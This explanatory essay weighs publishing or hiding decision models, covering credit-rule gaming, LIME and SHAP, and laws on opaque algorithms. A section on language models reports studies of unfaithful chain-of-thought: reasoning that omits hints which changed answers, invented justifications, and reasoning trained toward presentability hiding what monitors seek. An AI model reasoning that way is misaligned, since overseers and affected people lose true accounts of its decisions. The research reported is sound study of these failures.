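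In most of the cases where Wang and colleagues found that the employer prefers publication, applicants would be better off with secrecy, because they have to do the extra practice. This resembles the social burden of the higher cut-off, except that practice makes people more productive, while a purchased point achieves nothing. Both sides gain in some cases, when practice is only moderately demanding and the employer ends up hiring from both groups.

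The argument works only if there is a feature worth improving. The lender has two, income and timely payment. If it published its scorecard and the points for accounts became worthless, good borrowers would have more reason to pay their bills on time. A tax office has no comparable feature for a cheat to improve, other than whether he pays his taxes.

In *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, Kleinberg and Raghavan asked when a rule can lead people to put effort into improving instead of gaming. They proved that if any reasonable rule can do this, so can a simple linear one, which adds up points as the lender's scorecard does. The neural network may predict repayment better, but the lender doesn't need it to encourage good habits.

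### Gaming in the field

People game rules in practice, not only in mathematical models. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of a Colombian welfare programme in which local officials' knowledge of the eligibility formula was enough to allow manipulation amounting to 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also cite an experiment in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to report 16% fewer of them in a later survey, in order to seem poorer, even though no rule had been published.

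Neither case shows how much accuracy a decision-maker loses by publishing a rule, because neither compares the same rule with and without secrecy. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight made that comparison in Kenya. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of their paper, describes how they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded their phone use. Kenyan lenders use similar apps to decide who gets a small loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them. In one weekly message, they offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that the user was a high earner.

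In the first weeks, the researchers measured how easily people could change particular habits. They offered some participants a few shillings for each incoming call and others a few shillings for each text they sent, and compared the results with weeks without payment. The number of texts sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people called during working hours. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple totals easier than measures of how much habits varied from day to day.

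They used these results to build two kinds of rule, each with at most three features. The standard kind used the features that had best predicted income, or another target such as intelligence, while nobody had a reason to behave differently. The robust kind also accounted for how people would respond, so it gave less weight to habits that were easy to change. For income, the standard rule deducted about 0.4 shillings for each text sent, and the robust rule deducted about 0.1.

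The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a standard or a robust rule, and to secrecy or publication. Under secrecy, people learned only the target and the reward. Under publication, they also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all targets.

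| Rule | Kept secret | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased the error by 23%. Publishing a robust rule instead would increase it by only 9.3% over the secret standard rule, the comparison Björkegren and colleagues emphasise, or by about 11% over the robust rule kept secret. An earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), gave estimates of 17% and 6%, so the finding that publishing the robust rule adds less error is more reliable than the exact figures. That finding also holds only for all the targets together. For income alone, the difference between the two published rules could easily be due to chance.

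Secrecy therefore did help in Kenya, with both kinds of rule. What Ghalme and colleagues call the "price of opacity" was negative. As the theory predicts, people who had to guess the formula often guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when people could see the formula. But the wrong guesses hardly affected the app's accuracy. The secret standard rule did only about 3% worse than on data from weeks without incentives.

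One likely reason is that the participants had little chance to learn, since they faced a new, randomly chosen challenge each week. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) explains that nobody received a secret challenge after seeing the published formula for the same target. A real lender may use the same features for years, while its applicants tell each other what works. The experiment therefore measured the effect of secrecy before any information had leaked, when secrecy is most effective.

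The study also published its rules in the form that is easiest to game. Focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the researchers converted the formulas to whole numbers, such as five shillings for every ten calls. Few companies would explain a rule so well, and a rule with hundreds of features would be much harder to follow. Even before anyone tried to game them, the rules explained only about 3% of the differences in income between participants. It is hard to say whether a more accurate credit score would lose more or less accuracy to gaming.

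The participants also differed in their ability to game the rules. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who said they had advanced technical skills had an advantage of 9% on average. Hu and colleagues were concerned about this inequality, although a robust rule reduces the reward for such skills because it gives less weight to the habits that are easiest to change.

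Lenders with secret rules have also had sudden losses. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg report about a lender in Africa that scored people by their phone use. A con artist used 30 SIM cards to study its decisions for several months, worked out the algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. The secrecy slowed him down, but it also left the lender's honest customers knowing less about the rule than he did.

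Companies usually respond to such discoveries by retraining their models on newer data, but this can go wrong too. Suppose the invented lender notices that second accounts no longer predict repayment and stops giving points for them. People then stop opening accounts just to get a loan, so second accounts predict repayment again. At the next retraining the lender restores the points, and the gaming resumes. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show the danger, a standard rule cycled in this way and was still making very large errors after a thousand rounds. The robust rule avoided the cycle because it was designed from the start to account for people's responses.

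## Explaining a deep network after the fact

A lender that isn't worried about rivals or about applicants gaming its model may still be unable to say why its neural network refused someone. But it can produce a post-hoc explanation by running the finished network on many different inputs and comparing the results. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, describes three such methods for financial regulators: LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations.

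### LIME: a scorecard for one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which builds a simple model that imitates the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For the refused applicant with an income of $60,000 and one account, it would work like this:

1. Invent several thousand applicants by randomly changing her figures.
2. Run the network on each of them and record the score.
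3. Give more weight to the invented applicants who resemble her most.
4. Fit a short scorecard that matches the network's scores as closely as possible, above all for the applicants with the most weight.
5. Present the points on that scorecard as the explanation.

If *f* is the network, *g* the scorecard and *π(z)* the weight of an invented applicant *z*, LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

Σ *π(z)* · (*f(z)* − *g(z)*)² + a penalty for complexity

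The weight shrinks as *z* gets further from the real applicant, and whoever runs LIME decides how fast, which can change the explanation. Suppose income has no effect on the network's score up to $70,000, and every further $1,000 adds two points. The scorecard will give income no points if nearly all the weight goes to invented applicants within $5,000 of her income, but many points if the weight extends to people who earn $100,000. Both scorecards describe their neighbourhood correctly, but only the second would show her that a raise could help.

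Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model behaves too irregularly even close to the case being explained, there may be no simple scorecard that is faithful to it. They suggest reporting how well the scorecard fits.

LIME has proved useful for finding faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on messages it had not seen. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer can check such a clue against the data, so an occasional wrong one does little harm, but an applicant who gets a wrong reason in a letter usually has no way to check it.

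### SHAP: dividing up the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

Suppose a simplified version of the lender's network uses only income and late payments, and its average score is 40. An applicant with a high income and several late payments scores 10. To divide the 30-point difference between the two inputs, SHAP estimates what the network would score her using only some of her figures. The network needs a value for every input, so SHAP fills the gaps with other applicants' figures and averages the resulting scores. Suppose this average is 50 with only her income and 20 with only her late payments.

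SHAP then reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how far each one moves the score.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 40 to 50: +10 | 50 to 10: −40 |
| Late payments first | 20 to 10: −10 | 40 to 20: −20 |
| Average | 0 | −30 |

The total is right, since 40 + 0 − 30 = 10, but income gets a value of 0 even though it moved the score in both orders. In this network, a high income helps applicants in general but hurts this one, perhaps because people who can afford to pay on time and don't are a particularly bad risk. An applicant who reads that income contributed nothing will wrongly conclude that it played no part in her refusal. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, even when calculated exactly, the value can be 0 for a feature that affects the result and other than 0 for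 a feature that has no bearing on it.

For *n* features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ *v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and *v*(S) is the average score when the network has only the figures for the features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*. With 20 features there are over half a million such sets for each feature, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

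Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up a contribution from each feature, only the one based on Shapley values has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the model's output; a missing feature contributes nothing; and if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its contribution doesn't fall. These are sensible requirements for dividing up a total, but none of them ensures that an applicant can infer what would happen if she changed something.

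A SHAP value also depends on the comparison group. For the lender's original scorecard, it is the points per unit multiplied by the applicant's distance from the group's average. If the average applicant earns $70,000, the refused woman's $60,000 income counts 5 points against her. If the lender compares her only with people it approved, who earn $90,000 on average, the same income counts 15 points against her.

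### Counterfactuals: the nearest approval

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision, such as "we would have approved the loan had your income been $80,000". Such an explanation is meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. To produce one, the lender searches for hypothetical applicants whom the network approves, picks the one most similar to the real applicant, and reports how the two differ.

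Anyone with access to the network can check a counterfactual by running the network once. LIME and SHAP summarise thousands of runs, and a summary can be wrong about the case that matters to the applicant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also consider counterfactuals more suitable for ordinary consumers than technical explanations.

A true counterfactual can still leave out a lot. If the network also penalises the applicant's postcode, a letter about her income won't reveal it. The lender must also decide what "closest" means, since $20,000 of income and one more account are not in the same units, and different definitions can produce different letters. Finally, the statement describes only the current network, which the lender may have retrained by the time the applicant returns in two years with an income of $80,000.

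### When the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

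The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. They trained a neural network on records of 4,937 defendants, with seven features each, and used each method to rank the features by importance. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank highly the features that the other ranked low. The methods generally disagreed more on loan applications with twenty features, and more still on news articles, where every word is a feature. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a correlation of about 0.9, when both worked with patches of the image instead of single pixels.

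Some of this disagreement is harmless. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people, so the two can differ and both be right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement reveals something about the methods only if they explain the same output against the same baseline, and if random sampling hasn't caused the difference. But an applicant gets only one letter, and the lender chooses the method. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would decide between them. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as favouring a particular method, or didn't know.

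A single method can also give different explanations for nearly identical cases. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) applied LIME and SHAP to a linear model and a small neural network trained on the same artificial data. The explanations were stable for the linear model but varied considerably between neighbouring points for the network. This may be partly because both methods run the model on made-up cases. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes how LIME changes each feature independently, while the common version of SHAP combines the applicant's figures with those of other people. Such changes can produce a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the training data doesn't determine how a network should score that case.

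Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, tested how much SHAP's ranking of features by importance changes when a lender retrains its model. They used records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan to train 100 models that combined many decision trees. The models differed only in the random numbers used in training, and all were about equally accurate. SHAP ranked the credit limit first in 96 of them and second in the other 4. A feature of middling importance, which recorded whether the customer had carried over a balance in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79.

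These are averages over all accounts, so the reasons for a single refusal could vary more. The study also can't separate errors in SHAP from real differences between the models. If the models do reach similar results in different ways, SHAP may describe each one correctly. If an applicant's third or fourth reason is a feature of this kind, that reason would then depend partly on chance.

### Whether an explanation is faithful

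An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves in the case being explained. Researchers usually test this by changing the input and watching the output. To test sufficiency, they keep only the features the explanation names and check whether the output stays the same. To test comprehensiveness, they remove those features and check whether the output changes.

Suppose the lender's network refuses anyone with late payments or a low income, and an applicant has both. The explanation "late payments" passes the first test, because late payments alone are enough for a refusal. It fails the second, because without them the network would still refuse her for her low income.

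Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that these two tests and a third common one can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They concluded that the word "faithful" leaves some choices open, and that an auditor has to justify those choices by the purpose of the explanation. They applied this approach to the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants, and found that the setting justified some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure but left others unsettled. A lender's claim that its explanations passed a faithfulness test therefore means little unless the lender names the test and defends using it.

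Scores on any one test also vary with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on groups of equally good models. On its measure, random explanations score about 0 and perfect ones score 1. SHAP averaged 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on house prices, but they scored only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, which the models predicted from eleven correlated chemical measurements. Credit data also contain many correlated features.

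A refused applicant mostly wants to know whether she should raise or lower a particular figure. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that SHAP values can't guarantee her an answer. Two networks can have identical SHAP values for her even though a higher income would raise her score in one and lower it in the other. Without further knowledge of the network, she can't be sure of predicting the direction better than a coin toss would. The result covers any method whose contributions add up to the output and which treats separate features separately, as long as the model is as flexible as an ordinary neural network.

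A theorem about the worst case might not matter in practice, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They raised and lowered single features by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether the explanations had predicted the direction in which the network's output changed. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

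Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would show, with more than 90% reliability, whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, provided its output doesn't change too abruptly. A lender could do that for a small network very quickly. This favours counterfactuals over SHAP for telling applicants what to change, though SHAP may still help an engineer decide where to look first.

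A company can also deliberately produce plausible but misleading explanations, a danger that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list among these methods' limitations.

### Language models that write out their reasons

Large language models can produce reasons in plain English without any of these methods, but the text may leave out whatever determined the answer. This applies even to reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a bank used such a model to assess loans, it could send the applicant the chain of thought, but the applicant might still not learn the basis for the decision.

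To check for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they look at whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

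Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do noticeably better. It also depended on the hint. (The table leaves out the sixth kind, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.)

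| Content of the hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

A loan file might include a note that the bank has refused the applicant before. That note would resemble the first hint, which the models acknowledged least often.

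The exact rates are uncertain. Young had another AI model judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which counted certain key phrases as acknowledgement, gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model.

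Omitting a hint also doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that any short account of a vast calculation has to omit something. In some of the models tested, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When models were allowed to write more, the share that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. This defence works less well for a loan decision than for a puzzle, because an applicant can't contest the decision if the bank's letter omits the one fact that changed it, however accurate the rest of the letter is.

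Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined 15 leading models and found that they often leaned towards one answer because of how a question was phrased, then produced an argument for it.

Another kind of experiment tests whether the answer depends on the written steps. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut the text off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the answer is already fixed halfway through, the second half can't have produced it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the steps and finds that whether the answer follows them depends on the difficulty of the task. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer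 right, but models often continue writing long after they have settled on an answer. A routine loan application may be easy enough for a model to decide without the reasoning it writes.

### Tracing the calculation itself

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity instead of the text it writes. They break this activity down into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to something a person can name, and estimate how each feature affects the others and the output. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this with an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had invented plausible reasoning to support an answer supplied in the prompt. The researchers could see this in the traced calculation but not in the text.

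Tracing can therefore expose a false account, and some researchers are trying to automate the detection. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, described in words how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer, and trained a program to use these descriptions to identify where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful. Such a program can warn that a stated reason is false, but the warning doesn't reveal the actual reason.

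Estimates of what an internal feature does can also be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to estimate the influence of 116 internal features, then altered each one while the model was running. The estimates predicted moderately well which features mattered most, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two versions of the test. But they failed to predict whether a feature would push the output up or down, which is the least that someone refused a loan needs to know. A simpler measure predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41, so the failure may reflect a weakness of SHAP more than of tracing in general.

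All of this requires access to the network's internal activity. Outsiders can trace models with public weights, but they depend on the developer for access to other models.

### How an explanation can reveal the model

A faithful explanation reveals something about how the model behaves, and a rival can collect such information. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied how quickly a model can be reconstructed from its gradients. For the lender's scorecard, a single gradient gives the points for each feature, so only the cut-off is missing.

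A neural network takes longer to copy because its gradient differs from one applicant to another. For a network with one hidden layer of *h* units, Milli and colleagues proved that the number of gradients a copier needs grows only as *h* log *h*, regardless of the number of inputs. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, a copier who sees only the model's decisions needs at least on the order of *d* × *h* of them for a network with *d* inputs. Milli and colleagues' proof relies on assumptions about the weights and doesn't cover deeper networks such as the lender's.

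In an experiment with a deeper network that reads handwritten digits, ten gradients were enough to make a copy with 95% accuracy, whereas a copier who saw only the network's answers needed 1,000 of them. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold. These comparisons somewhat overstate how revealing gradients are, because a gradient for a 784-pixel picture contains 784 numbers, while an answer is a single digit. *SoK* also describes a later method that uses gradients to copy a model without any of the original kind of data.

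Each counterfactual reveals less, but it shows exactly where the cut-off lies. A rival that sees a plain refusal learns only that the applicant fell short. If the refusal adds "approved had income been $80,000", the rival also learns one of the three thresholds from which it could work out the lender's whole scorecard. Finding that threshold to the nearest $1,000 from approvals and refusals alone would take about seven applications, even if the rival halved the remaining range each time. A neural network has no short list of thresholds, but a rival could use many counterfactuals to train an imitation that is accurate near the cut-off, where accuracy matters most.

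The risk that a rival will use explanations to copy a model depends on who can ask for them and how often. A model is easy to copy if the service returns gradients for any input a customer submits. A lender that sends each genuine applicant one letter explaining its decision reveals little about a network with hundreds of features, unless a rival can collect thousands of letters. The risk of copying is a good reason to limit the number and precision of explanations, but not to refuse them to applicants.

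### Why developers hide the reasoning

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought and withheld the original. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the model's reasoning.

Revealing chains of thought could help a developer's rivals, because each one is a worked solution and a rival can train a cheaper model to imitate thousands of them. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and Young lists it among the methods that have produced reasoning models. The innovation argument for trade secrets is fairly strong here, since the rival saves much of the cost of discovering how to make a model reason well.

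OpenAI also argues that keeping a model's reasoning private helps developers monitor the model. A developer that publishes the reasoning has to make it presentable, and a model trained to write presentable reasoning may learn to leave out what a monitor is looking for. But when the reasoning is private, only the developer can read it.

Outside researchers lose a great deal of evidence as a result. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer of a model with visible reasoning. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who saw only the answers would therefore have found the hint mentioned in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for someone who also saw the reasoning. The gap was even larger for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B,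 which by Young's rough keyword count mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

A summary might omit such an admission, and a reader who can't see the original reasoning can't tell. Developers also can't easily give researchers access to the reasoning while keeping it from rivals, because both request it in bulk. Young's experiment alone required 41,832 runs.

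## Rules that keep opaque models out

A refusal letter based on LIME or SHAP can give the wrong reason without either the lender or the applicant noticing. Lawmakers who find that risk too great can ban a type of model from making certain decisions. They can also set a requirement for all models, such as accurate reasons for a refusal, so that a lender has to give up any model that can't meet it. Supervisors can discourage the use of a model without banning it, by asking so many hard questions about it that a bank prefers a simpler one.

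Research progress would affect these rules differently. If someone invented a perfectly faithful way to explain neural networks, a duty to give accurate reasons would no longer rule them out, and supervisors would have fewer concerns. But a ban would still apply until lawmakers or judges changed it.

### Algorithms that rewrite their own rules

In 2018 France's parliament voted to let public authorities make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators asked the country's constitutional court to strike the provision down. They argued that some algorithms learn while in use and revise the rules they apply. An authority using one would not know which rules had decided a person's case, and nobody could publish those rules in advance.

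In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the judges upheld the law but restricted its use. An authority must "master the algorithm process and its developments", as the Paris lawyer Marolleau (2018) translates the phrase, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to her. The judges concluded that some algorithms can never be the only basis for a decision. This is an outright ban, but it applies only if all of the following are true:

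- A public authority is making a decision about an individual.
- The authority relies on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm can revise its own rules.
- Nobody at the authority controls and approves the revisions.

The ban therefore doesn't affect the invented lender, which is a private company, or an official who looks at a score and then decides for himself.

The ban doesn't exclude neural networks as such, either, because it is aimed at unsupervised change. Suppose a French benefits office borrows the lender's network, trains it once, tests it and then freezes its 10,601 numbers. The network can't revise anything, so the ban doesn't apply. Suppose the office instead uses the scorecard, but lets a program adjust the points every night to fit the latest data. If nobody approves the new points, the office can't rely on the scorecard alone to make decisions, even though the model is interpretable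 and any clerk could read the points.

The frozen network still has to satisfy the duty to explain, which covers every algorithm that decides alone. The judges did not say whether an approximate explanation, such as one from LIME or SHAP, would be enough. They also described the permitted algorithms as applying rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. That description fits a scorecard better than a network whose weights were set by training. If the office retrains the network, it is unclear what approving the new version would involve, because an official can compare error rates but can't read the new weights as rules.

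The Conseil constitutionnel also ruled that an authority can't let an algorithm decide alone if revealing how it works would harm an interest that French law protects against the release of official documents. These interests include national defence, public security and the detection of offences. A benefits office may therefore keep its fraud checks secret so that people can't game them, but an official must then decide whether to stop someone's payments. When a person appeals against any automated decision, the authority must reconsider it without relying solely on the algorithm.

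### Screening air passengers

Under a 2016 European Union directive, airlines send their booking records to a national passenger information unit. The unit compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022).

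The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The judges held that this rules out artificial intelligence in self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

This too is an outright ban, and it covers a single activity. In one respect it is stricter than the French ban, which lets an authority consult an algorithm that revises itself as long as an official makes the decision. A passenger information unit may not use such an algorithm at all, even though an officer has to check every match by hand before passing it to the police. The judges feared that the technology would make this check pointless. If the officer can't find out why the program picked a passenger, she can't tell whether the match is a false alarm or the result of discrimination. The passenger would also have trouble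 challenging it in court.

That reasoning applies equally to a network that stopped learning a year ago. Its weights are fixed, so they are arguably pre-determined, but the officer still doesn't know why it picked the passenger. The wording adds to the doubt because the judges put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", although most machine-learning models finish learning before anyone uses them. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the reference to changes without human review suggests that the judges had only unsupervised systems in mind.

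A unit that relied on it would then have to show that its frozen network met the judges' other requirements:

- The criteria must target people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect, count circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as against them, and not discriminate even indirectly.
- The officer may pass on a match only if her own review gives grounds for reasonable suspicion.
- The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not show him the criteria at that stage.
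- A judge must be able to examine the criteria and the operation of the program. So must the passenger, unless state security is at risk.

A short list of criteria written by police officers could meet all of these duties, but most would be hard to meet with the network. For example, an officer could not easily establish that 10,601 weights give proper credit to circumstances in a passenger's favour.

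### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since 1976 the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given refused applicants a right to specific reasons. A lender whose model can't supply those reasons has to use another, though American law does not ban any type of credit model for being opaque.

Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the act, the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender has to give the principal reasons. It can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score.

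Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender must give reasons that the scoring system actually scored, and can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A refused applicant might therefore receive a letter that lists only "number of accounts in good standing" and "income", which is much less than the GDPR would give her in Vienna.

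The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest below the average are the principal reasons. With invented averages, the calculation for the refused applicant looks like this:

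| Factor | Her points | Average near the cut-off | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Accounts | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Late payments | 0 | −5 | None | −10 | None |

Her main problem is her accounts under the first method and her income under the second, and the lender may use either method. She would hear about both here because the scorecard has only three factors. If it had 400, the choice of method could determine which four she heard about. SHAP values depend on the comparison group in the same way.

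The neural network doesn't award points for individual factors, so the lender would have to estimate each factor's contribution with SHAP or a similar method. The duty is easier to meet because a notice need not tell the applicant whether to raise or lower a figure, which is where SHAP is least reliable. But the notice must name the right factors, and SHAP can assign a value of zero to one that affected the result. Whether a lender using a network can meet the duty therefore depends on how accurate the reasons must be and how the lender can prove their accuracy.

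The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, said in Circular 2022-03 that a lender may not use an algorithm so complicated that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to check the approximation, and that checking may be impossible for less interpretable models. In Circular 2023-03, it said that a lender could not tick the nearest reason on the government's sample form if the real reason was something else.

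The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website. Complex models are still not exempt, because the duty comes from the act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. A court could still decide that a lender broke the law by sending reasons it had no way of checking. But the agency no longer officially states that lenders must validate their approximations, and it may be less likely to act against them. Applicants can sue for damages themselves, though those who receive a plausible but wrong reason will rarely find out that they have a case.

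The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes. They narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, restrict credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and end disparate impact claims under the act. None of the three concerns refusal notices.

The end of disparate impact claims still matters for opaque models. Previously, an applicant could challenge a practice that looked neutral but put a group such as women at a disadvantage, even if the lender had not intended this. The lender then had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. A lender with a neural network therefore had good reason to find out how the network treated different groups. Under the new rule, neutral criteria are unlawful only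 if the lender designs or applies them as intentional proxies for a characteristic such as sex or race. Such an intention would be hard to find in a network's 10,601 numbers, because nobody chose them. Cooley points out that the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still allow disparate impact claims.

### What "sufficiently transparent" means

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act also imposes a duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring. Providers must design each system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

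The applicant is not the intended reader. Her right to an explanation lies elsewhere, in the GDPR and Article 86. Article 13 is for the bank that buys the system, and the provider has to give it instructions that cover, among other things:

- what the system is for, and how accurate and robust it is
- known circumstances in which it could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- how well it works for particular groups, where appropriate
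- what it can do to help explain its output, where applicable
- how people can oversee it, including any technical aids for interpreting its output

Suppose a company sells the invented neural network to a bank. In its instructions, the company might explain that, of every 100 past applicants with an estimate of about 0.6, 60 repaid. It might also warn that the estimates are unreliable for people under 21, who were rare in the training data, and that the bank should not use the estimates for business loans. A loan officer could then interpret an estimate and use it sensibly without understanding the network's weights.

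On this reading, which other parts of the Act support, Article 13 does not exclude deep networks. The words "where applicable" imply that some lawful systems offer little help in explaining their output. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to whatever interpretation tools are available. Article 15 has a special rule for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, to stop biased outputs from feeding back into their training. The rule would make no sense if Article 13 already excluded such systems.

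The preamble to the EU AI Act mentions concerns about opacity and states that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. A strict regulator could therefore conclude that error rates and warnings are not enough when a bank uses such a system for decisions as important as mortgages. But the regulator would have to explain why the Act requires "an appropriate type and degree" of transparency rather than interpretable models. The bank's duty under the GDPR to explain its decision to the applicant may constrain it more than the Act does.

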